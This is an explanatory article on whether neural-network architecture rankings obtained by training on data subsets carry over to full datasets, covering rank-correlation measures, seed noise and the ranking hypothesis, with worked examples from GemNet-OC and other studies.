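# Do rankings of neural network architectures on a subset of the data hold on the full dataset?

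## Why compare architectures on part of the data?

Researchers often save computation by comparing neural network architectures on a small subset of the data. They train each candidate on the subset, rank the candidates by error, and then train only the best one on the full dataset. This assumes that the architecture that does best on the subset would also do best on the full dataset.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error and changing the weights slightly to reduce it. The architecture is the part of the function that the designer fixes before training: how many layers there are, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. *GemNet-OC* (Gasteiger, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of that name that predicts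 the forces on atoms when a small molecule sits on the surface of a catalyst. Its designers had plausible alternatives to each of their decisions, which included having each atom exchange information with 30 neighbours, computing angles among groups of four atoms, and repeating the main processing block four times.

An ablation tests a single decision of this kind. Researchers remove or change one component, train the network again and measure how much the error changes. Besides the architecture, the designer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how large each change to the weights is).

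To compare architectures fairly, researchers divide their data into three parts. They adjust the weights on a training set, choose among candidates on a separate validation set, and estimate how good the chosen candidate is on a test set kept out of both steps. The candidate with the best validation score usually owes some of its lead to luck, so that score overestimates how good it is. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database covering 265 datasets, uses five random splits for the test set and, within each, five more for the validation set, so that comparisons don't depend on a single split.

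A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the standard definition. Write $M$ for a design together with its training procedure, $S_n$ for a training set of $n$ examples and $R(M(S_n))$ for the average error of the resulting model on new data. The learning curve is then

$$C_M(n) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(M(S_n))\right],$$

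the error that one should expect after training on $n$ examples, averaged over all the training sets of that size that chance might have supplied. Nobody can compute this average exactly. In practice researchers train on several random samples of each size, measure the error on held-out data and take the mean.

Confusingly, many people who work with neural networks also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, usually counted in epochs, or passes through the training set. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. The difference matters here because a run can be shortened either by stopping early on all of the data or by training to the end on a small part of it.

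### What the shortcut saves

Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20), the dataset behind GemNet-OC, has about 134 million training examples. Gasteiger and colleagues compared 18 model components and hyperparameter choices on OC20, six subsets of it, and two small molecular datasets. The analyses and models in the study took more than 16,000 GPU days, or about 44 years on one GPU. Even with that much computation, they could train each altered version only once on each dataset. They trained the unaltered network five times and assumed that the altered versions would vary by the same amount from run to run. The computation required therefore limits how many designs a group can try and weakens the evidence on each one.

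Training on less data takes less compute, though not in proportion. OC-2M, a subset of OC20, holds two million randomly chosen examples, 1.5% of the total. But training passes over a small set many times, and the runs on OC-2M had processed 56 million examples on average by the time they converged, about 28 passes. At the speed that Gasteiger and colleagues measured for GemNet-OC on the full data, 18.3 examples per GPU per second, that takes roughly 35 GPU days. A single pass through OC20 would take about 85. The subset therefore reduces compute by a factor of about 2.4, far less than the 67 that the dataset sizes suggest, though the saving would be larger if the full run also needed many passes.

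Comparing ten architectures, each with twenty combinations of hyperparameters and three repeats, takes 600 training runs, and 599 of the resulting models will never be used. Companies that build large AI models face the same problem on a much bigger scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Their figures for two Chinese developers, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These estimates rely on assumed processor prices and utilisation rates, and the remaining spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it pays for comparing architectures.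 Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat the cost of experiments as the main reason to want small ones that transfer to large models.

### The question, stated exactly

Take two designs, A and B, a full training set of $N$ examples and a smaller number $n$. Suppose that A has the lower expected error after training on $n$ examples:

$$C_A(n) < C_B(n).$$

Does it follow that $C_A(N) < C_B(N)$?

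The subset only needs to rank the architectures correctly. Both designs will nearly always do worse with less data, but that doesn't matter as long as A stays ahead. If A's error is 8% on the subset and 5% on the full dataset, while B's is 9% and 6%, the subset gives the correct ranking even though both error rates are much higher than on the full dataset.

The statement also compares expected errors, whereas an experiment measures the errors of particular runs. A design can have the lower error on the subset because its one training run happened to go well. When two designs are close, a single run of each may not show which has the lower expected error at $n$, let alone at $N$. A reversal between the subset and the full data may then be only seed noise, the variation between repeated runs with different random choices.

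When there are more than two candidates, how much of the ranking needs to hold depends on its use. A group that wants one architecture to deploy needs only the winner to stay the same. A group that wants to know which components help, or that plans to carry the best five designs forward, needs more of the order to hold. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the order within any pair could change on the full dataset. Viering and Loog point out that the usual practice of summarising each method by one score at one sample size hides such changes. They advise benchmark designers to test at several sizes, since one method can be better with little data and another with much.

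### Fewer test questions, or fewer training examples

People use "benchmark subset" to mean either a smaller set of test questions for a finished model or a smaller set of examples to train a model on. Both kinds of subset are claimed to preserve the ranking, and it is easy to mistake evidence about test questions for evidence about training on less data.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) give a good recent example of cutting test questions in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their benchmark has 240 tasks that measure how well an AI agent works in a team, for instance whether it refuses an unsafe shortcut or checks the work it takes over. A full evaluation runs every task five times, or 1,200 runs per entry. They picked 40 tasks, five from each of the eight dimensions of teamwork, with a search that kept adding the task that best reproduced the full score.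 They then ranked 25 entries (19 models, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort) on the 40 tasks and on all 240. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. With 17% of the runs, the smaller set therefore reversed the order of about nine of the 300 pairs of entries.

The 0.94 is somewhat inflated because the search chose tasks using the same 25 entries it was scored on. When Wu and colleagues chose the tasks using half of the entries and ranked the other half, tau averaged 0.89, compared with 0.88 for random subsets of the same size. Careful selection hardly improved the ranking, as one would expect if using a subset mainly reduces precision.

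Statistics supports that reading. If a finished model answers a fraction $p$ of all possible questions correctly, its score on $m$ random questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The quantity $p$ is a property of the model and does not depend on $m$, but measuring it with fewer questions gives a noisier estimate. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted shorter tests because evaluating one mid-sized language model on a large suite often takes about 1,000 GPU hours. Their results on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with some 10,000 questions, provide a check on real data. When they predicted each model's full score from random subsets, going from 50 questions to 400 cut the prediction error from 2.57 to 0.89. That is a factor of 2.9, and the formula predicts $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

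This holds for a subset that resembles the full test. A badly chosen subset can introduce systematic error. Wu and colleagues found 28 tasks that at least 95% of the entries passed, and a test made only of those would leave most entries nearly tied. But a poor test subset is easy to fix, since the models already exist and can be tested on more questions.

Training an architecture on less data gives it different weights, and so produces a different model. Gasteiger and colleagues trained GemNet-OC once on the two million examples of OC-2M and once on all of OC20, and tested both models on the same test set. The average error in the predicted forces was 24.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström for the model trained on the subset and 20.7 for the one trained on everything. A larger test set would have given a more precise value for each error but would not have closed the gap. The only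 direct way to learn how an architecture does with 134 million training examples is to train it on that many, which is the computation the subset was meant to avoid.

So a tau of 0.94 between the rankings from a short test and a long one is no evidence that training on a small set ranks architectures correctly. From here on, "subset" means a training subset.

### An early warning, and an early method

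Researchers saw the difficulty long before networks reached their present size. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wrote *Learning Curves* (1993), training one digit-recognition network on the full database took weeks. The paper describes what it calls the naive strategy of shrinking the database until every candidate can be trained in a reasonable time, then keeping the best one. It calls the assumption behind this strategy "questionable" and illustrates the problem with three learning curves. The classifier with the lowest error at 10,000 examples was the wrong choice for any database of more than 15,000.

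Their alternative was to train each candidate at several small sizes and extrapolate. Cortes and colleagues assumed that the error on new data falls towards a limit $a$ as the training set grows, that the error on the training examples rises towards the same limit, and that both gaps shrink as a power of $n$:

$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}.$$

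Adding the two equations gives the constant $2a$, and subtracting them gives $2b/n^{\alpha}$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The sum therefore gives the limit $a$, and the slope and height of the line give $\alpha$ and $b$. Suppose a classifier has a test error of 7% and a training error of 3% at 1,000 examples, and 6% and 4% at 4,000. The sum is 10% both times, so $a$ is 5%. The difference halves from 4 percentage points to 2 when $n$ quadruples, so $\alpha$ is one half. At 64,000 examples, the difference should be half a percentage point and the test error should be 5.25%.

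They tried this when deciding whether to replace LeNet, an established network for recognising handwritten digits, with a version that had additional feature maps, the grids in which such a network records where a visual pattern occurs. The full database had 60,000 digits. After training on 12,000, it was already clear that the new network would be more accurate, but the group wanted to know by how much before committing three weeks of computing to it. A fit to three measured points predicted a test error less than half that of the old network. They ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of closely related networks whose order was already clear before the extrapolation.

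Later work is less favorable to extrapolation as a way of choosing between models. Yan and colleagues report that fitted curves often fail to beat the naive strategy of picking whichever algorithm is best at the largest size tried so far. Their data are tables like those used in business and medicine, and most of their learners are not neural networks. For language models, Lourie and colleagues find that the loss follows a power law even in very small networks if researchers tune them thoroughly, but that small errors in the fit compound as the curve is extrapolated further.

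## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

To check a training subset, researchers train the same candidate architectures on the subset and on the full dataset, rank them by each set of scores, and compute how well the two rankings agree. They usually summarize the agreement with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Three coefficients are in common use, and the same experiment can give 0.7 on one and 0.9 on another.

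### The three coefficients

Suppose there are $n$ candidates, and candidate $i$ scores $x_i$ after training on the subset and $y_i$ after training on the full data.

Kendall's tau is about pairs. Any $n$ candidates form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A pair is concordant if the same candidate has the better score both times, and discordant if the better one changes. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

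$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If there are no ties, every pair is one or the other, and a little algebra gives the share of pairs in opposite order:

$$\frac{D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}.$$

A tau is easiest to read by converting it to the share of pairs that change order between the two rankings. At a tau of 0.9, 5% of pairs change order. At 0.8, 10% do, and at 0.5, 25% do. At 0, half do, which is the average for two unrelated rankings.

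Ties are common when the validation set is small, and they need a different denominator. *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a study of ways to predict a network's accuracy with little compute, divides $C - D$ by $\sqrt{(C+D+U)(C+D+T)}$, where $T$ and $U$ count the ties in the two rankings. With ties, the conversion to swapped pairs is approximate.

Spearman's rho starts from ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

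$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If one of ten candidates drops four places and the others stay in order, four pairs are discordant and tau is 0.82. Tau is also 0.82 if four separate pairs of neighbours trade places. Rho is 0.88 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

Rho usually comes out higher than tau, so a rho from one paper can't be compared with a tau from another. Su, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search*, trained 6,561 small image classifiers separately and compared their accuracies with a faster proxy, in which all the candidates use weights from one large shared network. When the shared network was trained in the standard way, rho was 0.89 and tau was 0.72. A tau of 0.72 means that about 14% of the pairs were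 in the wrong order, which is hard to infer from rho.

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means. It equals 1 when the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a rising straight line. If training on less data raises every candidate's error by the same amount, or multiplies it by the same factor, r does not change. (Spearman's rho is Pearson's r applied to the ranks.)

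Tau and rho ignore the size of the differences, so a swap between two designs with nearly equal errors lowers them as much as a swap between designs that are far apart. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) therefore report r alongside tau in *HARENA*, a benchmark of networks that recognise human activities from wearable sensors. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of 14 datasets and ranked 17 methods by their average score on each group. The median tau was 0.68, so about one pair of methods in six changed order, but the median r was 0.87. The groups contained different datasets, not different amounts of training data, but tau and r are calculated the same way in both cases.

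Pearson's r has the opposite fault, since it depends on the differences between scores and not on their order. The top two designs can trade places with almost no effect on r if a third design scores far below them. Pearson's r can also be well below 1 when the two rankings are identical.

### Five models, two training sets

Both effects appear in the force errors that Gasteiger and colleagues list for five models trained on OC-2M (2 million examples) and on all of OC20 (134 million). The errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

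| Model | Validation, 2 million | Validation, 134 million | Test, 2 million | Test, 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-OC | 25.7 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| GemNet-dT | 29.5 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 24.2 |
| SpinConv | 36.2 | 41.2 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| DimeNet++ (larger version on 134 million) | 65.7 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 31.3 |
| SchNet | 78.3 | 56.8 | 77.1 | 54.7 |

SpinConv ranks ahead of DimeNet++ by validation error on the subset but behind it on the full data. The other nine pairs keep their order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The rank differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. Pearson's r is 0.77.

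The two rankings by test error are identical, so tau and rho are both 1. Pearson's r is only 0.89, because the error of DimeNet++ halved with more data while the errors of the other four models fell by 14–29%.

I would not read much into the one swap, and neither should anyone else.

The full-data DimeNet++ was a larger network than the one trained on the subset, so its entry reflects the effects of both more data and more weights. SpinConv's validation error rose from 36.2 to 41.2 with 67 times as much data, while its test error fell from 35.5 to 29.7. On the full data, its validation and test errors differ by 11.5, compared with at most 3.0 for the other four models. Something specific to that run or its evaluation is a more likely explanation than the network getting worse with more data.

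Tau also depends on which score is used to rank the models. Gasteiger and colleagues report how closely the predicted forces match the true forces in direction, where 1 is perfect. By that measure, SpinConv leads DimeNet++ on the test set by 0.475 to 0.222 after training on the subset, but trails the larger DimeNet++ by 0.539 to 0.544 after training on the full dataset. Tau is therefore 1 for one score and 0.8 for another, with the same models, training data and test examples.

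### Seed noise lowers the agreement

Two rankings can disagree even when the data is the same. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) describes an experiment in which 32 randomly chosen architectures were each trained twice with different random seeds. The tau between the two rankings was 0.48, so 26% of the pairs, or about 129 of 496, changed order. Test accuracy changed by only 0.13% on average, but the architectures' accuracies were close enough for this to reorder those pairs.

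The same paper compares rankings of another 32 architectures at two network depths and finds a tau of 0.54. Changing only the seed gave no better agreement, so this tau doesn't show that depth reorders architectures. Similarly, a subset that reaches a tau of 0.5 on candidates like these may rank them about as well as a second full training run would.

The standard theory goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, in 1904. It needs the idea of reliability, which *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines as the share of the differences between the things being measured that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Suppose each architecture's observed score is its true score plus independent noise. If the true scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$ across architectures, the noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and each score is an average over $R$ seeds, then

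$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}.$$

Independent noise does not change the covariance in the numerator of Pearson's r, but it inflates both variances in the denominator. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \cdot \text{rel}_y}.$$

If the reliability is 0.8 on the subset and 0.9 on the full data, even a perfect subset would show a correlation of only about 0.85, the square root of their product. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.75 by it gives an estimated true correlation of 0.88. This correction holds for r and roughly for rho. For tau, it is simplest to train the candidates twice on the full data and compare the subset's tau with the tau between those two rankings.

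Measuring the size of the noise requires repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, does this by training several models with the same configuration, averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints, and taking the standard deviation across models. When retraining takes too much compute, the paper instead uses the variation among the final checkpoints of a single run, which can miss differences between runs.

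For image classifiers, *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports that accuracy has an average standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points across seeds, from 500 architectures with five seeds each. The difference between single runs of two architectures then has a standard deviation of $0.16\sqrt{2}$, or 0.23 points. If the noise is roughly normal, an architecture that is truly 0.1 points worse scores higher about one time in three. When five runs of each are averaged, it still scores higher about one time in six.

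Another way to find the ceiling is to split the runs in half. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses this method to study which problems a language model gets better at during later training. It splits the independent runs into two equal groups, correlates the group averages, and averages that correlation over every possible split. If the result is $h$, the usual formula gives the reliability of all the runs together as $2h/(1+h)$, and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. The problems themselves accounted for only about a third of the variance in a single run's gains, yet the ceiling for averages over runs was about 0.9. The same procedure works with architectures in place of problems.

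Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling can give a meaningless result. *Measured or Real?* correlates two measures of how hard a training image is, each averaged over two seeds, across about 500 images in each class of CIFAR-100. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, as low as −0.06, and the corrected correlations were impossible. Architecture comparisons commonly use two seeds per candidate, so the same thing could easily happen there.

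With a fixed number of runs, more seeds per architecture reduce the bias from noise but leave fewer architectures from which to estimate the correlation. For example, 60 runs could cover 30 architectures twice or 12 architectures five times. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) examines this trade-off for a different problem, predicting how a model changes when its training examples change. It proposes using only a few seeds per item, estimating the noise variance from those repeats, and subtracting it.

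### Weak candidates raise the agreement

Adding a few bad architectures to a comparison is an easy way to get a high correlation, since almost any subset will rank them last. In the five-model example, SchNet is last in both validation rankings. Removing it changes nothing about the other four models, but the swapped pair, SpinConv and DimeNet++, becomes one of six pairs instead of one of ten. Tau drops from 0.8 to 0.67, rho from 0.9 to 0.8, and Pearson's r from 0.77 to 0.40.

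The effect can be much larger. Suppose ten good designs change order in 15 of their 45 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.33. Add ten bad designs that always rank below the good ones and also change order in 15 of their own 45 pairs. Now 30 of the 190 pairs are swapped and tau is 0.68, although the subset is no better at choosing among the good designs.

In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) compared 18 ways of preparing an image network before training it on new tasks. They looked for groups of five tasks that would rank the methods as the whole suite did, and the best groups reached a tau of 0.96 or more. But the methods ranged from some that did worse than no preparation to the strongest available, and they caution that the small groups may be less reliable for telling similar models apart.

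Their tables also give each method's average accuracy after training on 1,000 examples per task and after training on each task's full dataset. Only 4 of the 153 pairs of methods change order between the two, so tau is 0.95. Agreement is very good, but the accuracies on 1,000 examples range widely, from 31.9% to 67.5%, and all four swaps are between neighbours in the ranking. Among the six best methods, 1 of the 15 pairs changes order and tau is 0.87. The methods are also different ways of preparing a network, mostly with the same architecture, so these tau values do not carry over directly to rankings of architectures.

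Burzer and colleagues dealt with the problem by computing agreement for only 17 of the 19 methods in their benchmark, those that came within five points of the best on at least one dataset. They excluded k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, older methods that scored poorly on nearly every dataset and would have inflated the agreement.

Restricting the comparison to strong candidates makes noise a problem again, because the true differences shrink more than the noise does. In the reliability formula, $\sigma_T^2$ falls and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ stays nearly the same. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) reports a rho below 0.1 between two training seeds among the best 20% of networks. A subset can hardly be expected to reproduce an order that the full data does not reproduce. This noise matters for ablations, where the variants are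 usually much closer to one another than the five models in the table.

### Few candidates leave a wide interval

Comparisons on the full dataset often rest on a handful of architectures. Fisher's method gives a rough idea of how uncertain the correlation is. It transforms r into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95% interval is $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and the inverse transformation, $r = \tanh z$, turns its two ends back into correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.8, the intervals are:

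| Candidates | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

With five candidates, the confidence interval for the correlation covers nearly the whole range from a useless subset to a perfect one. With ten candidates, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value of 0.4, and two subsets that score 0.7 and 0.9 are not clearly different.

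The method assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the candidates are independent draws from a larger population. Ten variants of one network are not independent, so the real uncertainty about other architectures is larger. The interval should be slightly wider for rho. For tau, researchers often resample the candidates at random many times and look at the spread of the resulting tau values.

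Even a small sample can show that two rankings are related. Five candidates can be ordered in 120 ways, and only five of those orders disagree with a given ranking on at most one pair, so a random order would reach a tau of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. A tau that high is reasonable evidence that OC-2M ranks the five models better than guessing would, but very little evidence of how much better.

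### Errors at the top

Telling good architectures apart matters more than telling bad ones apart, so *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) adds measures that cover only the top of the ranking. The most common is top-k overlap, or Precision@K, which is the share of the $k$ best candidates on the subset that are also among the $k$ best on the full data. In the five-model example, the overlap on validation error is 2 out of 2 for the top two and 2 out of 3 for the top three.

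Overlap can be too strict for a group that plans to retrain a shortlist on the full data, since the group needs only one excellent candidate on the list. The survey *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes N@K for this purpose. N@K is the best full-data rank among the subset's top $k$ architectures, so a value of 1 means that the shortlist contains the best architecture on the full data. *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search* (2025) reports both kinds of measure alongside tau.

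A subset can have a high tau and still pick the wrong architecture. Suppose it ranks 20 candidates correctly except that it puts the best one fifth. Four of the 190 pairs are swapped, so tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.98, but the subset picks the second-best candidate, and even a shortlist of its top four misses the best. If the subset instead ranks the first 15 correctly and reverses the last five, ten pairs are swapped and tau is lower, at 0.89, but it picks the best candidate.

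None of these measures shows how much the wrong choice costs. Regret does. It is the full-data accuracy lost by picking the subset's winner instead of the true one. For a shortlist $S_k$ of the subset's $k$ best candidates,

$$\text{regret}_k = \max_i\, y_i - \max_{i \in S_k} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the full-data accuracy of candidate $i$. (With errors in place of accuracies, the maxima become minima and the sign changes.) *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search* uses the second term on its own, under the name "discovered performance". In the five-model example GemNet-OC wins on both training sets, so the regret is zero even though tau on validation error is 0.8.

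Burzer and colleagues compute a similar quantity, how far each method is behind the best one on each dataset. By this measure, CNN-HAR, a simple convolutional network, looks like a safer choice than a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees. The random forest came first on six datasets and CNN-HAR on five, but the random forest was 7.6 points behind the best method on average, compared with 3.1 for CNN-HAR.

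Measuring regret requires repeated runs as much as measuring correlation does. Luck inflates the best score, so the first term of the formula tends to be too high. If 20 equally good architectures are each trained once, with the seed noise of 0.16 points found in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, the highest score will be about 0.3 points above the average. An architecture picked at random will then appear to have about 0.3 points of regret, although its true regret is zero.

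## Do architectures keep their order at every training-set size?

The strongest claim that they do is the ranking hypothesis, which Bornschein, Visin and Osindero of the research company DeepMind put forward in *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020). They trained image classifiers on subsets of four datasets, from a few images per class up to the whole training set, and found no reliable change in the order of the architectures. The hypothesis is that if $C_A(N) < C_B(N)$ at one training-set size $N$, then $C_A(n) < C_B(n)$ at every other size $n$, smaller or larger. It comes with conditions:

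- Both networks are sufficiently large. In the experiments, a network was large enough if doubling its number of weights brought no noticeable improvement.
- Both networks stay well beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a network is only just able to fit its training examples with almost no error.
- Both are trained with a well-tuned optimizer, the procedure that turns measured errors into changes of the weights.
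- The datasets of different sizes all come from the same underlying distribution, as random subsets of one dataset do.
- The order is one of expected performance, so a single run may contradict it.

A researcher using a subset only needs architectures to have the same order at the subset's size and at the full size. But if they keep their order at every size, the choice of subset size affects only compute and noise.

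### The experiments

The four datasets were MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), EMNIST (112,800 handwritten characters in 47 classes), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes). The smallest subsets held about 20 images for MNIST and EMNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 2,300 for ImageNet.

On the handwriting datasets, Bornschein and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. One of the MLPs used dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10 they compared an MLP, a simple convolutional network, ResNet-20, a Wide ResNet and five designs from NAS-Bench-101, a catalogue of convolutional networks with known accuracies. To check whether mediocre architectures also keep their rank, they discarded the worst 10%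 of the catalogue and picked the five designs at even intervals from the rest. On ImageNet they used slightly enlarged versions of the convolutional networks VGG-16, Inception, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. They added S3TA, which processes an image in several glimpses, because its different structure made it more likely to change rank as the training set grew.

They chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and training-set size from a fixed list of candidates. They trained with 30 random seeds on the three smaller datasets and 5 on ImageNet. The number of weight updates was the same for every subset size. On ImageNet it was 250,000 updates with 256 images each, so a network training on 12,800 images saw each image about 5,000 times. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from networks trained for this long, but people who use subsets to save computation usually stop much sooner.

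No two architectures had learning curves that crossed outside their uncertainty bands. Bornschein and colleagues also varied the activation function, normalisation layers and number of layers. Many of these changes moved the curves, but none produced a clear crossing.

The subsets were simple random samples. Bornschein and colleagues also tried class-balanced sampling, which gives every class the same number of examples, and saw no reliable improvement. Their datasets already have fairly even classes, so this result may not hold when some classes are rare.

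Smaller subsets did not require smaller networks either. A ResNet-101 with four times the standard number of channels, and so about 16 times as many weights, did no worse than the standard one even with 2.3 images per class. ResNet-101 came close to its best performance at about the same width with 10,000 images as with 1.2 million. This makes the size condition easier to meet, because a network that is large enough for the full dataset can be used unchanged on the subsets.

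### Calibrating the loss

Most of these comparisons use cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When a large network trains on few examples, its predictions become more and more confident after it has fitted the training set, so its rare mistakes add a lot to the average. The cross-entropy on new images then rises even though the share of wrong answers stays flat.

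Temperature calibration corrects this with a single number. The network produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gains a divisor $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Bornschein and colleagues set aside 10% of each subset (50% for the NAS-Bench-101 designs) and used this held-out data during training to adjust $T$ but not the weights. Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so calibration doesn't change the predicted class. Their main conclusions also hold when they rank the networks by error rate.

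### Why a subset can separate models better than the full data

With almost no data, a calibrated network can do little better than give each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$, so all architectures start with a cross-entropy near $\ln K$, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet. With unlimited data, sufficiently large and well-trained networks should all approach the same minimum loss, which is above zero because some images are ambiguous. The gap between two architectures is therefore close to zero at both extremes and widest somewhere in between. If the full dataset is larger than the size where the gap is widest, a subset can show a larger gap than the full dataset does.

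A larger gap is only useful if the noise does not grow as fast. Bornschein and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio. If $\Delta = L_A - L_B$ is the difference between the final losses of two models, then

$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta^2}{\operatorname{Var}[\Delta]}},$$

which is the size of the gap divided by its standard deviation. They estimated it by resampling their runs 1,000 times. If the differences between pairs of runs are roughly normal, a ratio of 1 means that one run of each model gives the wrong order about 16% of the time. At a ratio of 2 the figure is about 2%.

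Suppose that two networks differ by 0.02 on the full data, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and by 0.10 on a subset, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The subset is twice as noisy, but the difference on it is 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1 on the full data, so a single comparison on the subset is much more likely to pick the better network.

On ImageNet, 128,000 images gave a good ratio. To measure the savings, Bornschein and colleagues trained ResNets with a rule that lowered the learning rate whenever the calibrated loss stopped improving and ended the run when the rate reached a thousandth of its starting value. Training on the 128,000 images took 4 to 7 times fewer updates than training on all 1.28 million. That is less than the tenfold cut in data, but it would allow at least four runs on the subset in place of each full run, and averaging four runs halves the noise.

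The advantage of a smaller training set depends on where the full dataset lies on the learning curve. On CIFAR-10, the architectures' losses were still far from any shared minimum after training on all 50,000 images, so there is less reason to expect the gap between them to be widest at a smaller size.

### Why the order might hold

Bornschein and colleagues know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, offer a partial explanation. They compare a network that trains on a limited dataset, going over it many times, with an identical network that gets new examples at every update. The error of the first is then

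$$E_{\text{limited}} = E_{\text{fresh}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the cost of reusing examples. If $\varepsilon$ is small for all architectures, the ones that learn fastest from an endless supply of data will also be the best on a limited supply, and the two rankings will largely agree.

To test this they needed far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so they generated 6 million similar ones with an image model. They drew 500 random convolutional architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights and trained each on 50,000 images for up to 100 passes, and on 5 million images for a single pass. The two errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. (The error here is one minus the probability given to the correct class.)

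Errors that agree to within 3 points can still put similar designs in a different order. If reuse raises one network's error by 3 points and leaves another's unchanged, any lead of less than 3 points can reverse. Both versions of a network also had the same number of updates. Someone with 5 million images would normally train for longer, and the experiment doesn't show how the 500 architectures would rank after that.

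Another argument starts from the shape of the curves. Viering and Loog discuss a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, who found that the error of neural networks falls as a power of the training-set size, $C(n) = a\,n^{-c}$, with $c$ between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent $c$ depended mostly on the kind of task, while the architecture and optimizer mainly set the constant $a$. If two architectures share the same $c$, the ratio of their errors is

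$$\frac{C_A(n)}{C_B(n)} = \frac{a_A}{a_B},$$

which doesn't depend on $n$, so the curves can't cross. But Viering and Loog point out that Hestness and colleagues neither measured how well the power law fitted nor compared it with other formulas. The law also appeared only after careful tuning of the settings and the network size at each $n$, and it broke down for small samples. Even a small difference in $c$ would make the curves meet at some size.

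### How far the evidence reaches

A crossing inside the uncertainty bands would not have counted against the hypothesis, so the experiments say little about architectures that are nearly equal. Their estimates of description length show how close some pairs were. The description length of a dataset is the cost of sending its labels one at a time, each predicted by a model that has trained on the labels before it:

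$$\text{DL} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

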